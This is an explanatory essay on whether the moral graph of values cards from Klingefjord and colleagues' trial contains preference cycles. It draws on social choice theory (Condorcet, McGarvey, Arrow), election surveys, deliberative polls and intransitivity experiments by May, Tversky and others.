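Counting chains in the moral graph could therefore reveal an order even if cycles are too rare to reveal it. But this would fail if GPT-4 mostly paired values that rank close together. A value has near neighbours both above and below it, so about half the pairs of arrows would form chains even in a perfect order.

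### How little a few triangles can tell

Raters are unlikely to be either perfect or no better than coins. Suppose the values have a true order, and each arrow points the right way with probability *q*, independently of the others. Take three values with C above B and B above A. Their arrows can form a circle in two ways:

- A to B, B to C and C to A, which takes two right arrows and one wrong one and has probability *q*²(1−*q*);
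- A to C, C to B and B to A, which takes one right arrow and two wrong ones and has probability *q*(1−*q*)².

The sum is *q*(1−*q*), since *q* and 1−*q* add up to 1. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya obtain the same result for tournaments in which the better player wins every match with a fixed probability.

| Chance that an arrow is right (*q*) | Share of triples that are circular |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
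| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 |

The share of circular triads falls only slightly at first as *q* rises above 50%. Arrows that are right 70% of the time contain a good deal of information about the order, but they produce almost as many circular triads as coin flips. Here *q* is the accuracy of an arrow after the votes have been pooled, which can be much higher than the accuracy of a single rater. If 21 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 83% of the time.

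With two fully compared triples, about the number the random benchmark gives for the trial, the chance of seeing no circular triad is 56% if *q* is 0.5 and 83% if *q* is 0.9. Seeing none or seeing at least one would be unsurprising at either value of *q*.

Researchers would need 34 triples that share no pairs to have at most a 5% risk of mistaking coin flips for order and at least an 80% chance of recognising order when *q* is 0.9. On average, coin flips would make 8.5 of these triples circular, and arrows with *q* = 0.9 would make about 3. The researchers would conclude that there is an order if four or fewer were circular. They would reach that conclusion 4.9% of the time with coin flips and 81% of the time with *q* = 0.9. Telling *q* = 0.7 from coin flips to the same standard would take about 700 triples.

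The number of complete triples grows with the cube of the number of arrows, so a random graph of 85 values would need about 250 arrows, not 1,600, to contain 34 complete triples. Choosing the triples deliberately is more reliable. At 120 answers per triple, with every move told in both directions, 34 triples would take 4,080 answers, or 1,360 people judging three stories each.

Comparing every pair among seven values produces 35 triples from only 21 pairs, but those triples contain less information than 35 separate ones. Each arrow belongs to five triples, so one wrong arrow can make several of them circular at once, as the dog's choice of apple did.

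Other projects have plenty of triples. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) had language models judge which of two homeless people should have priority for housing. In one dataset of 325 single adults, the models compared 40% of all pairs, chosen at random. The probability that all three pairs in a triple were compared is 0.4³, or 6.4%, which gives about 363,000 fully compared triples. The share of these that are circular is an unbiased estimate of the share in the complete graph, provided that the choice of pairs did not depend on the judgments. Random selection meets this condition, but the moral graph does not because its filters removed arrows based on how people had voted.

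Assuming a single *q* is also a simplification, because people make more mistakes about values that are nearly equal. Pokharel and colleagues simulated a judge of this kind, with items spaced evenly along a scale. Almost all of its circular triads involved close neighbours, so the share of circular triads fell towards zero as they added items. But with their language models, the share stayed roughly constant however many people the models ranked. Nobody knows which pattern human judgments of wisdom follow. If they resemble the simulated judge's, triples of widely separated values would contain almost no cycles even when raters could not tell neighbouring values apart. In that case, the 34 triples would have to include close neighbours as well.

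## Can a group produce a cycle when every rater is consistent?

Yes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. This is now called a Condorcet cycle, and three raters with three values cards are enough to produce one. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rank the cards from the example about advising someone in distress.

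| Rater | Wisest | Second | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Independence | Listening | Frank counsel |
| Ben | Listening | Frank counsel | Independence |
| Chloe | Frank counsel | Independence | Listening |

Ana and Ben find listening wiser than frank counsel, so the arrow from frank counsel to listening wins by two votes to one. Ana and Chloe vote for the arrow from listening to independence, and Ben and Chloe vote for the arrow from independence back to frank counsel. The three arrows form a cycle, and each has a two-thirds majority.

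Each of the three raters supports two of the cycle's arrows and rejects the third, and each rejects a different one. Asking them to check their rankings for mistakes would not help, because the rankings contain none.

### Consistent raters can produce any set of arrows

Longer and more tangled cycles can arise in the same way. In 1953 David McGarvey proved that for any pattern of majority arrows, with or without cycles, there is a group of consistent voters who would produce it. The proof is a recipe. To get an arrow from X to Y, add two raters:

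- one who ranks Y first and X second, followed by all the other values in some order;
- one who ranks all the other values first, in the reverse order, followed by Y and then X.

Each arrow from X to Y gets two raters, who both find Y wiser than X. They disagree about every other pair of values, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. With all the raters included, each arrow has a two-vote majority and every pair without an arrow is tied.

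The trial graph has 100 arrows, so 200 raters with consistent rankings of all 85 values could have produced it. Another 200 such raters could have produced a graph with a cycle through all 85 values. But the majorities in McGarvey's recipe can be very thin, 101 votes to 99 here, and larger majorities rule out more cycles.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that the problem is not limited to majority rule. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) states the theorem for rules that meet two conditions. First, if everyone ranks Y above X, the group must too. Second, the group's ranking of X and Y may depend only on how individuals rank those two. With three or more options, the only such rule that always turns complete, transitive individual rankings into a complete, transitive group ranking is a dictatorship, which copies one person's ranking.

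A moral graph meets the second condition when it decides each arrow from the votes on that pair alone. But it may leave pairs unranked, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. A graph containing only the arrows that every rater accepts would always be transitive, but it would leave unranked any pair on which even one rater dissents. Endriss and Grandi show that under somewhat weaker conditions than those that force a dictatorship, the only possible rules are oligarchies, which draw exactly the arrows that all members of some fixed subgroup accept. Their results cover many kinds of graphs, so they apply whether an arrow means "preferred to" or "wiser than".

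### How often majorities run in a circle

Researchers have also tried to work out how often cycles occur. The simplest model gives each voter a random ranking, with all rankings equally likely. Three options can be ranked in 6 ways, so three voters can have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle appears only when the voters hold Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rankings, one each, or the three rankings that produce the opposite cycle. Each case can happen in 6 ways, so the probability is 12/216, or 5.6%. It rises to 8.7% with 101 voters and approaches 8.8% as the group grows.

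If coin flips decided every comparison, 25% of triples would be circular, so consistency reduces the rate by almost two thirds even among voters who have nothing else in common. A consistent voter who supports two arrows of a cycle has to oppose the third, which makes it harder for all three to win. The chance that no option beats all the others rises with the number of options. With 25 random voters, it is 8.4% for three options, 24% for five and 48% for ten.

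The model is unrealistic because it assumes a population that is evenly split on every pair. Under that assumption, chance differences in who votes decide each majority, however many people vote. But if 55% of a population find listening wiser than frank counsel, a large enough sample will almost always show that majority. A cycle can then persist only if the population's own majorities form one. Other models of voters give much lower rates. When simulated voters prefer the candidates whose positions are closest to their own, cycles occur in 5% of elections with 100 voters and 0.06% of those with 10,000.

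It has been hard to learn from real elections how often cycles occur, because most ballots record only a first choice. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed studies of 265 elections and concluded that the paradox's relevance was still unsettled. The studies had found a cycle in 25 elections, or 9.4%, but that may be an overestimate, since researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains one. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, for instance, reported a cycle in a poll about whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister. Regenwetter and colleagues (2007), in *The unexpected empirical consensus among consensus methods*, compared Condorcet's method with two other classical voting procedures in four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates. The three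 procedures agreed far more than theory had led people to expect.

The largest body of evidence comes from *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), which used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. About 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings and computed every pairwise majority. Cycles left no winner in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru in 2011, and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. The Peruvian cycle disappeared once they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Of 8,099 triples of parties or candidates, 5 were circular, whereas random rankings would have produced about 700.

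This is strong evidence that cycles are rare when large electorates judge political parties, but it applies only partly to values cards. Rating three parties with numbers always produces a consistent ranking, so the surveys could detect cycles that come from combining people's ratings but not cycles in one person's judgments. The surveys also averaged about 1,730 respondents per election, whereas an arrow in the moral graph trial rested on about 21 votes at most.

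Smaller groups produce more cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, analysed over 10,000 of its non-political polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, but only 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. The polls varied in their number of options, so these rates do not apply directly to triples, but they suggest that a moral graph with 21 votes per arrow would have more cycles than a national election survey, even if its raters agree just as much.

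### When the options lie on a line

Cycles are rare in elections partly because voters tend to see the parties in the same order from left to right. A voter's ranking is single-peaked on such a line if the voter likes options less the further those options are from their favourite in either direction. If everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line, majority votes cannot form a cycle, and with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

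An example with three values shows why. Suppose raters order the cards by how much the adviser steers the person, with frank counsel at one end, listening in the middle and independence at the other end. Single-peakedness then means that nobody ranks listening last. A cycle from frank counsel to listening to independence and back to frank counsel needs a majority who find independence wiser than listening. Those raters must all rank frank counsel last, so they also find independence wiser than frank counsel. Because they are a majority, the arrow from independence back to frank counsel cannot win. The same argument rules out the opposite cycle.

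The rankings of Ana, Ben and Chloe do not fit any arrangement of the cards on a line, because whichever card goes in the middle, one of them ranks it last.

The condition doesn't have to hold for everyone. Barbaro and Kurella found two very narrow majorities among three parties in the 2017 Dutch election. The conservative-liberal VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 8 votes in a sample of 938, and the centrist D66 beat the VVD by 15. A cycle would have appeared if both majorities had flipped. That was very unlikely, because only about 5% of respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, which is the only ranking that helps to flip both. Most people saw D66 as between the other two, and fewer than 20% ranked it last.

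Political theorists have suggested that discussion can create this kind of structure where it is missing. People who talk an issue through may come to agree on what they disagree about, even if they still disagree about the answer. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this idea with nine Deliberative Polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. In such a poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend in moderated small groups and question sessions with experts, and then answers the same questions again. Across the nine polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven.

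For each issue, List and colleagues found the line on which the most participants had single-peaked rankings and calculated the share who did. On average, this share rose by 10 percentage points. The change depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

| Prior public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | +14.1 |
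| Moderate | 3 | 31% | +11.6 |
| High | 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

The shares before discussion cannot be compared directly between issues with three options and issues with four. With three, some line always fits at least two thirds of strict rankings, but with four, the best line may fit only a third. List and colleagues adjusted for this and found the same pattern in the changes. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on how towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue, where the options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing.

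Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average and rose on only four of the thirteen issues, so people were not simply converging on one answer. Learning seems to have mattered, since single-peakedness rose by 15 points among participants who knew the most at the end and by 5 points among the rest. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment within the New Haven poll in which half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. On revenue sharing, most or all of the increase in each half came around the time that half discussed it, which supports the view that discussion caused the increase.

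On all thirteen issues, one option beat or tied with every other before the weekend, and one did afterwards, so the study does not show that discussion removed any cycles. The argument that discussion protects against cycles rests on the link between single-peakedness and the probability of a cycle, which List and colleagues confirmed with a million simulated sets of rankings.

Discussion may also fail to help, or make matters worse. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated deliberation on a computer and found that it can create incoherent group preferences when participants are strongly biased towards their own opinions. Agreeing on a line is also demanding, because people have to pick the same dimension, place the options on it in the same order, and judge each option by its distance from their favourite. On abortion, one person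 may arrange the values cards by how much weight they give to religious teaching, and another by how far they leave the decision to the woman. Each ranking can be single-peaked on its own line, but this does not prevent a cycle.

Participants in the moral graph trial read stories containing moral reasoning before they voted, which is one element of deliberation. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 70% of them said they had learned something about other people's values. But participants did not discuss the stories with one another and typically finished in 15 minutes. The polls in the study by List and colleagues took a weekend, so their results are only weak support for expecting the same effect here. Nobody in the trial ranked a set of cards, so the share of single-peaked rankings is unknown. Asking each participant to rank three cards before and after reading the stories would be an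 easy way to measure it.

### How large a majority rules out a cycle?

A moral graph can also prevent some cycles by requiring more support from raters for each arrow. The only premise needed is that a consistent rater cannot support every arrow in a cycle.

Suppose the same *n* raters judge all *k* arrows in a cycle of *k* values. A consistent rater supports at most *k*−1 of the arrows, because supporting all *k* would mean ranking a value above itself. The arrows therefore receive at most *n*(*k*−1) votes in total. If each arrow had the support of more than (*k*−1)/*k* of the raters, the total would be more than *k* × *n*(*k*−1)/*k*, or *n*(*k*−1), so such a cycle cannot exist.

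| Length of cycle | Impossible if every arrow has more than |
|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 85 | 98.8% |

The bound cannot be lower, because Ana, Ben and Chloe produce a cycle in which each arrow has exactly two thirds support. For a longer cycle of length *k*, *k* raters whose rankings are rotations of one another reach the bound in the same way.

A simple majority, the rule Klingefjord and colleagues describe, is therefore too weak to exclude even the shortest Condorcet cycles. If every arrow had the support of 17 out of 20 raters, or 85%, cycles of up to six values would be impossible. Excluding every possible cycle among 85 values would take nearly unanimous support for every arrow. These guarantees hold only if the percentages include everyone who read the story, even people who answered "not sure". If the organisers leave those answers out, a few raters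 with firm views can give an arrow 100% support, and the threshold no longer rules out cycles.

The same arithmetic can reveal individual inconsistency. Suppose the same raters judge all three arrows of a cycle, and each arrow gets 80% support. The shares total 240%, but consistent raters can contribute at most 200%. At least 40% of the raters must therefore have endorsed all three arrows, so the cycle cannot be entirely due to combining different people's views. This would be an easy first check on the trial's one cycle if the data show how many people voted for each arrow, although different people judged different arrows in the trial.

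A high threshold for drawing arrows can hide a majority cycle by leaving out one of its arrows. Suppose 40% of raters share Ana's ranking, 30% Ben's and 30% Chloe's. Then 70% find listening wiser than frank counsel, 70% find independence wiser than listening, and 60% find frank counsel wiser than independence. These majorities form a cycle, but a two-thirds rule removes the last arrow and leaves a chain with independence at the top. PageRank would then give independence indirect support from people who voted for listening over frank counsel, even though 60% of raters think frank counsel is wiser than independence.

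### When different people judge different arrows

The proof assumes that the same people judge every arrow, or at least that each arrow's raters are a fair sample of the same population. In the moral graph trial, each person read only three stories, so the graph can contain cycles that would not appear if everyone had judged every arrow.

Suppose 60% of a population rank independence above listening and listening above frank counsel, while the other 40% hold the reverse ranking. If the same 21 people judge all three pairs, the side with more members on the panel wins every pair, so no cycle can form. If each pair goes to a separate panel of 21 people chosen at random, the larger side wins each pair about 83% of the time. Because the smaller side sometimes wins by chance, the three results form a cycle about 14% of the time. With 101 people on each panel, cycles form about 2% of the time.

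Using a separate panel for each pair also removes the benefit of individual consistency. If all rankings are equally likely and a large group judges every pair, 8.8% of triples are circular. If each pair has its own panel, the three results are independent and the rate rises to 25%, the coin-flip rate. The coin-flip benchmark therefore suits the trial better than the lower figures from voting theory, at least where few people judged more than one arrow of the same triple.

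Larger panels help only if raters are assigned to them at random. The trial's software instead showed people the stories closest to their own card. In the next example, three groups of equal size each hold one card and judge only the move away from it.

| Card held by the group | Move the group judges | The group's ranking, wisest first |
|---|---|---|
| Frank counsel | From frank counsel to listening | Independence, listening, frank counsel |
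| Listening | From listening to independence | Independence, listening, frank counsel |
| Independence | From independence to frank counsel | Frank counsel, independence, listening |

Every group unanimously endorses the move it sees, so the graph contains a cycle in which each arrow has 100% support, and no support threshold would have prevented it. If everyone had voted on every pair, two of the three groups would have found independence wiser than frank counsel, and the graph would have had a clear order.

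Researchers who evaluate AI systems have a similar problem, because their raters also see only some of the options. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, propose a method that allows for circular group preferences and estimates them from such partial data. It makes two standard assumptions: that every set of options has some chance of being shown, and that in any given context the people who see a set answer as the others would have. The trial probably violated both. GPT-4 never proposed most pairs, and the people who saw a story were chosen for their values. Assigning stories at random would meet the second assumption.

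### When arrows come from different contexts

Mixing contexts can produce a cycle even if all raters agree. Suppose their shared ranking of the three values depends on the situation.

| Context | Ranking, wisest first |
|---|---|
| A friend has just had bad news | Listening, frank counsel, independence |
| A friend keeps returning with the same problem | Independence, listening, frank counsel |
| A friend is about to sign a bad contract | Frank counsel, independence, listening |

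These rankings are the same as Ben's, Ana's and Chloe's, but each belongs to a context instead of a person. If the graph combines the arrow from frank counsel to listening in the first context, the arrow from listening to independence in the second, and the arrow from independence to frank counsel in the third, it will contain a cycle, even if all three rankings came from a single rater.

Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values separately for each context, so this kind of cycle doesn't necessarily affect which values win. Ma and colleagues also separate contexts, estimating a table of group preferences for each.

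Keeping contexts apart works only if their labels are specific enough. "When advising someone in distress", one of the trial's contexts, could cover all three situations in the table. One rater may imagine a bereavement and another a looming deadline, so they would be answering different questions, but their arrows would go into the same context. Narrower labels would reduce this confusion but leave fewer votes in each context, and smaller panels produce more cycles by chance. The trial's 1,500 answers were too few to divide among many more contexts.

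### Does it help to know how values relate?

In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that a moral graph may overcome some of the impasses of social choice theory, the field that Condorcet and Arrow founded. They reason that it records how values relate to each other and to contexts, not only what people prefer. They cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that the lesson of Arrow's theorem was to use broader information in collective decisions. They leave a full argument for later work.

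Sen's point is sound, but the kind of information added matters. If we could measure on a common scale how much each person would gain from each option, we could rank the options by total gain, and that ranking could not contain a cycle. A moral graph, however, contains only majority verdicts on one pair at a time, which are enough to produce the cycle in Condorcet's example. The example works the same way whether Ana, Ben and Chloe are reporting what they prefer or what they find wiser.

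The extra information could still help in practice. Recording contexts removes the cycles that come from mixing situations. Judgments of wisdom may also be more alike than preferences, as they were for the trial's Republican and Democrat who agreed on a third value. If such agreement is common, the combinations of rankings that lead to cycles will be rare, as they are among voters who place parties on a left-to-right line. Klingefjord and colleagues say that participants overwhelmingly agreed on the direction of the arrows, which is encouraging, though GPT-4's stories may have swayed the participants.

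Balancing values are the most distinctive part of the proposal. For example, someone might write a card for well-timed frankness that says when to listen, when to step back and when to speak plainly. If majorities found it wiser than each of the three values in the cycle, the cycle would remain but would no longer affect which value is wisest. Similarly, Barbaro and Kurella found four elections in which some parties formed a cycle while another party beat them all. But no theorem guarantees that such a value exists. By McGarvey's result, a new card could instead lose to one of the old ones and become part of a longer cycle.

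PageRank produces a ranking of the values even when the arrows form a cycle, but only by giving up one of Arrow's conditions. Votes on listening can change how it ranks independence against frank counsel, so adding or removing a third card may reverse the order of the other two. Any voting system could give up the same condition to get a ranking, without collecting any facts about how values relate.

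An experiment could test whether the additional information reduces cycles. Researchers would show all participants the same sets of three cards, asking a random half which value they would rather an adviser held and the other half which value is wiser. Everyone would judge all three pairs in one fixed context, without a story to persuade them. If the second half produced clearly fewer majority cycles, the difference would be due to the wisdom question itself, because both halves would have the same cards, context and voting rule.

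## Do individual people judge in circles?

Some people judge in circles when an experimenter picks options meant to produce a cycle. It is much less clear that their underlying preferences are circular, because people can give the same answers by making mistakes or changing their minds between questions. Most of the evidence comes from choices between gambles, college applicants or marriage partners, and very little comes from moral judgments.

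### Counting considerations

A single person can produce a Condorcet cycle by treating considerations as voters. Suppose a rater uses three criteria to compare the three cards about advising someone in distress.

| Consideration | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Frank counsel | Independence | Listening |
| Comfort | Listening | Frank counsel | Independence |
| Lasting benefit | Independence | Listening | Frank counsel |

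If the rater judges the card that wins on more considerations to be wiser, then frank counsel beats independence, independence beats listening, and listening beats frank counsel. Ben, Ana and Chloe held these same rankings, but here one rater holds them all.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested whether 62 college students judged in circles. The students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time, and could not answer "no preference."

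| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Sixty-two students chose between three candidates, two at a time. Candidate A beat B on intelligence and wealth, B beat C on intelligence and looks, and C beat A on looks and wealth. Seventeen students (27%) chose in a cycle, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* that the other 45 were consistent, and that 21 of them ranked the candidates by intelligence.

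The number of cycles is unremarkable, since coin flips would have produced 15 or 16. Their direction is more striking, because coin flips would have sent about half of them the other way. But it does not prove that the students were counting attributes. Suppose each student judged each pair by a single attribute, picked at random each time. Two of the three attributes favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. Such a student would produce May's cycle with probability (2/3)³, or 30%, and the opposite cycle with probability (1/3)³, or 4%. Among 62 students, about 18 would produce May's cycle and 2 the opposite one, which is close to what May found. May asked each question only once, so we cannot tell from the results whether the students had circular preferences or their attention shifted between attributes.

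Judgments can form a cycle even when a more decisive win is required. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine two options ranked on a dozen equally important attributes, where one wins on 11 and it would be very tempting to call it better. With twelve options, calling one better than another whenever it wins on 11 attributes can produce a cycle, for the same reason that a group's arrows can form one when each has the support of 11 raters out of 12.

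### Small differences that add up

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied another way to arrive at a cycle. An employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience, but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. The employer therefore ignores differences of up to 3 points and picks the more experienced applicant in those cases. Suppose three people apply:

- the first has an IQ of 115 and seven years of experience;
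- the second has an IQ of 118 and four years;
- the third has an IQ of 121 and one year.

The employer prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third, because the applicants in those two pairs are only 3 points apart. But the third applicant is 6 points ahead of the first, so the employer prefers the third to the first. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder.

A rater could treat values cards in the same way. In a series of cards, each could be slightly less frank but clearly kinder than the one before. A rater who cares most about honesty but overlooks small losses of it would judge each card wiser than the one before, and then judge the first card wiser than the final one.

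To test whether people choose like this, Tversky designed five gambles. Gamble *a* paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and had a 1/24 higher probability of winning, down to gamble *e*, which paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Each gamble's card gave the prize in figures but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours but the better odds when comparing *a* and *e*.

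Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who had chosen the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and had preferred *e* to *a*. If all 18 had guessed, about three would have qualified. The eight returned once a week for five weeks and judged every pair 20 times in all. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. The first participant's choices show the pattern clearly.

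| Choice | Share of 20 trials |
|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 75% |
| *b* over *c* | 85% |
| *c* over *d* | 80% |
| *d* over *e* | 85% |
| *e* over *a* | 85% |

Six of the eight participants had majority choices that formed a cycle, and the result was statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. One participant explained choosing the bigger prize when the difference between two gambles was small, as it was between neighbours, and the better odds when it was big, as it was between *a* and *e*. When asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, the participant answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

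Tversky argued, correctly, that screening does not affect whether a particular person's choices are circular. But because of the screening, six out of eight is not an estimate of how common such people are. The pattern also depended on the gambles. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original set, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability. Guessing would have produced between 5 and 6.

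In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky kept 15 of the students, estimated how large a gap in ability each one tended to ignore, and designed new applicant profiles around that gap. In the test session, 31% of triples were circular. Tversky calculated that a consistent order with some variability would have produced 20%, and that the small-differences rule would have produced 30%. None of the participants had noticed that their choices were circular, and a few denied it and asked to see the records.

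### Comparing item by item

Both routes to a cycle depend on comparing options directly. If a person gives each option its own score and picks the higher one, the choices cannot form a cycle, because numbers don't. The alternative is to compare two options one attribute at a time, decide how much each difference counts, and add up the results. In Tversky's notation, *x* beats *y* if

Σ φᵢ(*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*y*)) > 0,

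where *u*ᵢ is the value of an option on attribute *i* and φᵢ converts a difference into an advantage or disadvantage. Someone who counts attributes treats every difference as +1 or −1, whatever its size. Someone who ignores small differences sets φᵢ to zero below a threshold. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this procedure is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if every φᵢ is proportional to the difference. It then gives the same answers as scoring each option separately.

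Tversky expected people to compare item by item when they see the attributes side by side. The moral graph trial may have encouraged this, because Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 work out how the items on the first card applied to the second before it wrote the story. A rater could then easily judge the change one item at a time.

Cycles can also arise because cards list different items. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy in which people gave more weight to an attribute when both options had a score on it than when only one did. Suppose one card handles honesty well and comfort less well, a second handles comfort well and independence less well, and a third handles independence well and honesty less well. Each pair shares one concern, and a rater who gives that concern the most weight finds the second card wiser than the first, the third wiser than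 the second, and the first wiser than the third.

### Circular preference, slip or change of mind?

A person who sees the same two gambles 20 times will rarely choose the same one every time. Researchers therefore need a way to tell whether mixed answers come from a circular preference, from a consistent preference with occasional slips, or from a preference that changes between trials.

Tversky used a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a person who chooses *x* over *y* at least half the time and *y* over *z* at least half the time also chooses *x* over *z* at least half the time. Slips alone should not break this condition as long as the person chooses correctly more often than not.

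A person's choices can form a cycle over time if she changes her mind, even when her ranking is consistent at any given moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober give an example in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). An adviser always meets her student at the place closest to where she has just taught, and she teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day. On any given day, she ranks the three places consistently by distance. Over the term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. This is a Condorcet cycle in which the days of the week are the voters.

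Regenwetter and colleagues therefore prefer a mixture model. It assumes that a person always has some consistent ranking in mind but may have a different one on each trial. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is the total probability of all the rankings that put *x* above *y*. This leads to a limit called the triangle inequality:

P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1.

The probabilities of the three choices that make up a cycle can add up to at most 200%. The same limit applies to a group of consistent raters.

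Neither condition implies the other. The adviser's choices break weak stochastic transitivity, but their percentages add up to exactly 200%, which the mixture model allows. Another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But this adviser chooses C over A 30% of the time, so the percentages for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 210%, which no mixture of consistent rankings can produce.

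Tversky's results look weaker under either condition once the statistics are corrected. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had compared the test statistic with the wrong distribution. With the right distribution, only one participant departed significantly from weak stochastic transitivity. A 2005 Bayesian analysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson supported Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not include the mixture model among the models it compared.

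Six of the same eight people exceeded the mixture model's limit somewhere, but only one did so significantly. For example, Tversky's first participant chose *a* over *d* 45% of the time, *d* over *e* 85% and *e* over *a* 85%. These add up to 215%, which is 15 points over the limit, but with 20 trials per pair that excess is only about one standard error.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students judged Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set of money gambles with equal expected values, and a third set with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. Each student saw each pair 20 times and made 818 choices, including practice rounds and filler questions. Two of the 54 sets of choices, both from the same student, broke the limit significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three.

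These results do not show that everyone was consistent. A person with a circular preference who answers against it one time in three would support each of the cycle's three arrows two-thirds of the time, for a total of 200%, which passes the test. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture including circular preferences might also explain their data, though they see no need for one when a simpler model fits.

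Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist at California State University, Fullerton, has raised another objection. Choice rates leave out which answers a person gave together. For example, imagine two raters who each judge all three pairs in many rounds:

- the first always has one of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rankings in mind, each a third of the time;
- the second endorses the whole cycle in half of the rounds, and in the rest has one of the three opposite rankings in mind, each equally often.

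The first rater never endorses a full cycle and the second does so half the time. But both raters support every arrow two thirds of the time, so no test based on those rates can tell them apart.

Birnbaum's experiments support much the same conclusion, despite this disagreement over method. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, returned to Tversky's design, and their results cast doubt on the small-differences rule. Birnbaum (2010) tried three new tests and found few people whose choices fitted any version of the rule. *Risky decision making* (2016) describes the earlier evidence for systematic intransitivity as not decisive.

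*Transitive Mate Preferences* reports a more recent experiment on May's subject, the choice of romantic partners. Participants chose repeatedly between potential partners for both short-term and long-term relationships. The researchers compared four models that assume consistent preferences with four that allow cycles, and all the consistent models explained the choices better. Stable circular preferences therefore seem uncommon, even with the kinds of options that May and Tversky used to produce them.

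### Moral judgments

Few experiments have looked for cycles in moral judgments. Rose came close in *A Study of Irrational Judgments* (1957) by asking people which of two crimes was more serious. The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who used it in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* to measure how much offences such as murder, smuggling and bootlegging differ in seriousness.

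Rose had 74 sociology students judge every pair among 13 crimes, with no ties allowed, and then do so again two months later. Only three students produced no cycles. The group produced 341 cycles in the first session and 336 in the second, or between four and five per student each time. That is very few if each was a cycle of three, since 13 crimes form 286 triples and random answers would make about 70 of them circular.

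More than 90% of the cycles in the first session did not recur in the second, and Rose attributed these to carelessness. The rest involved crimes that the students had earlier ranked close together. Rose concluded that the students had no real preference between these crimes and had picked one only because the instructions required it. The figures fit this explanation, since a student who guessed about three similar crimes would repeat a particular cycle, in the same direction, one time in eight.

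This result gives some hope that moral judgments are orderly, but it is limited evidence about wisdom. Seriousness may be closer to a single scale than wisdom is, since most people can rank murder above smuggling without weighing several considerations. Rose also did not choose the crimes to provoke cycles. Tversky thought that earlier studies had missed systematic cycles partly because no theory had guided their choice of options, and the same could be true here. An experiment with values cards that each have different strengths, like May's marriage partners, might give a different result.

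### What the trial could have detected

The moral graph trial adds almost nothing to this evidence, because a participant's three stories would rarely have linked three cards to one another. If the graph's 100 arrows were placed at random and each participant received three of them at random, the chance that any of the 500 participants saw three stories like that would be less than 1%.

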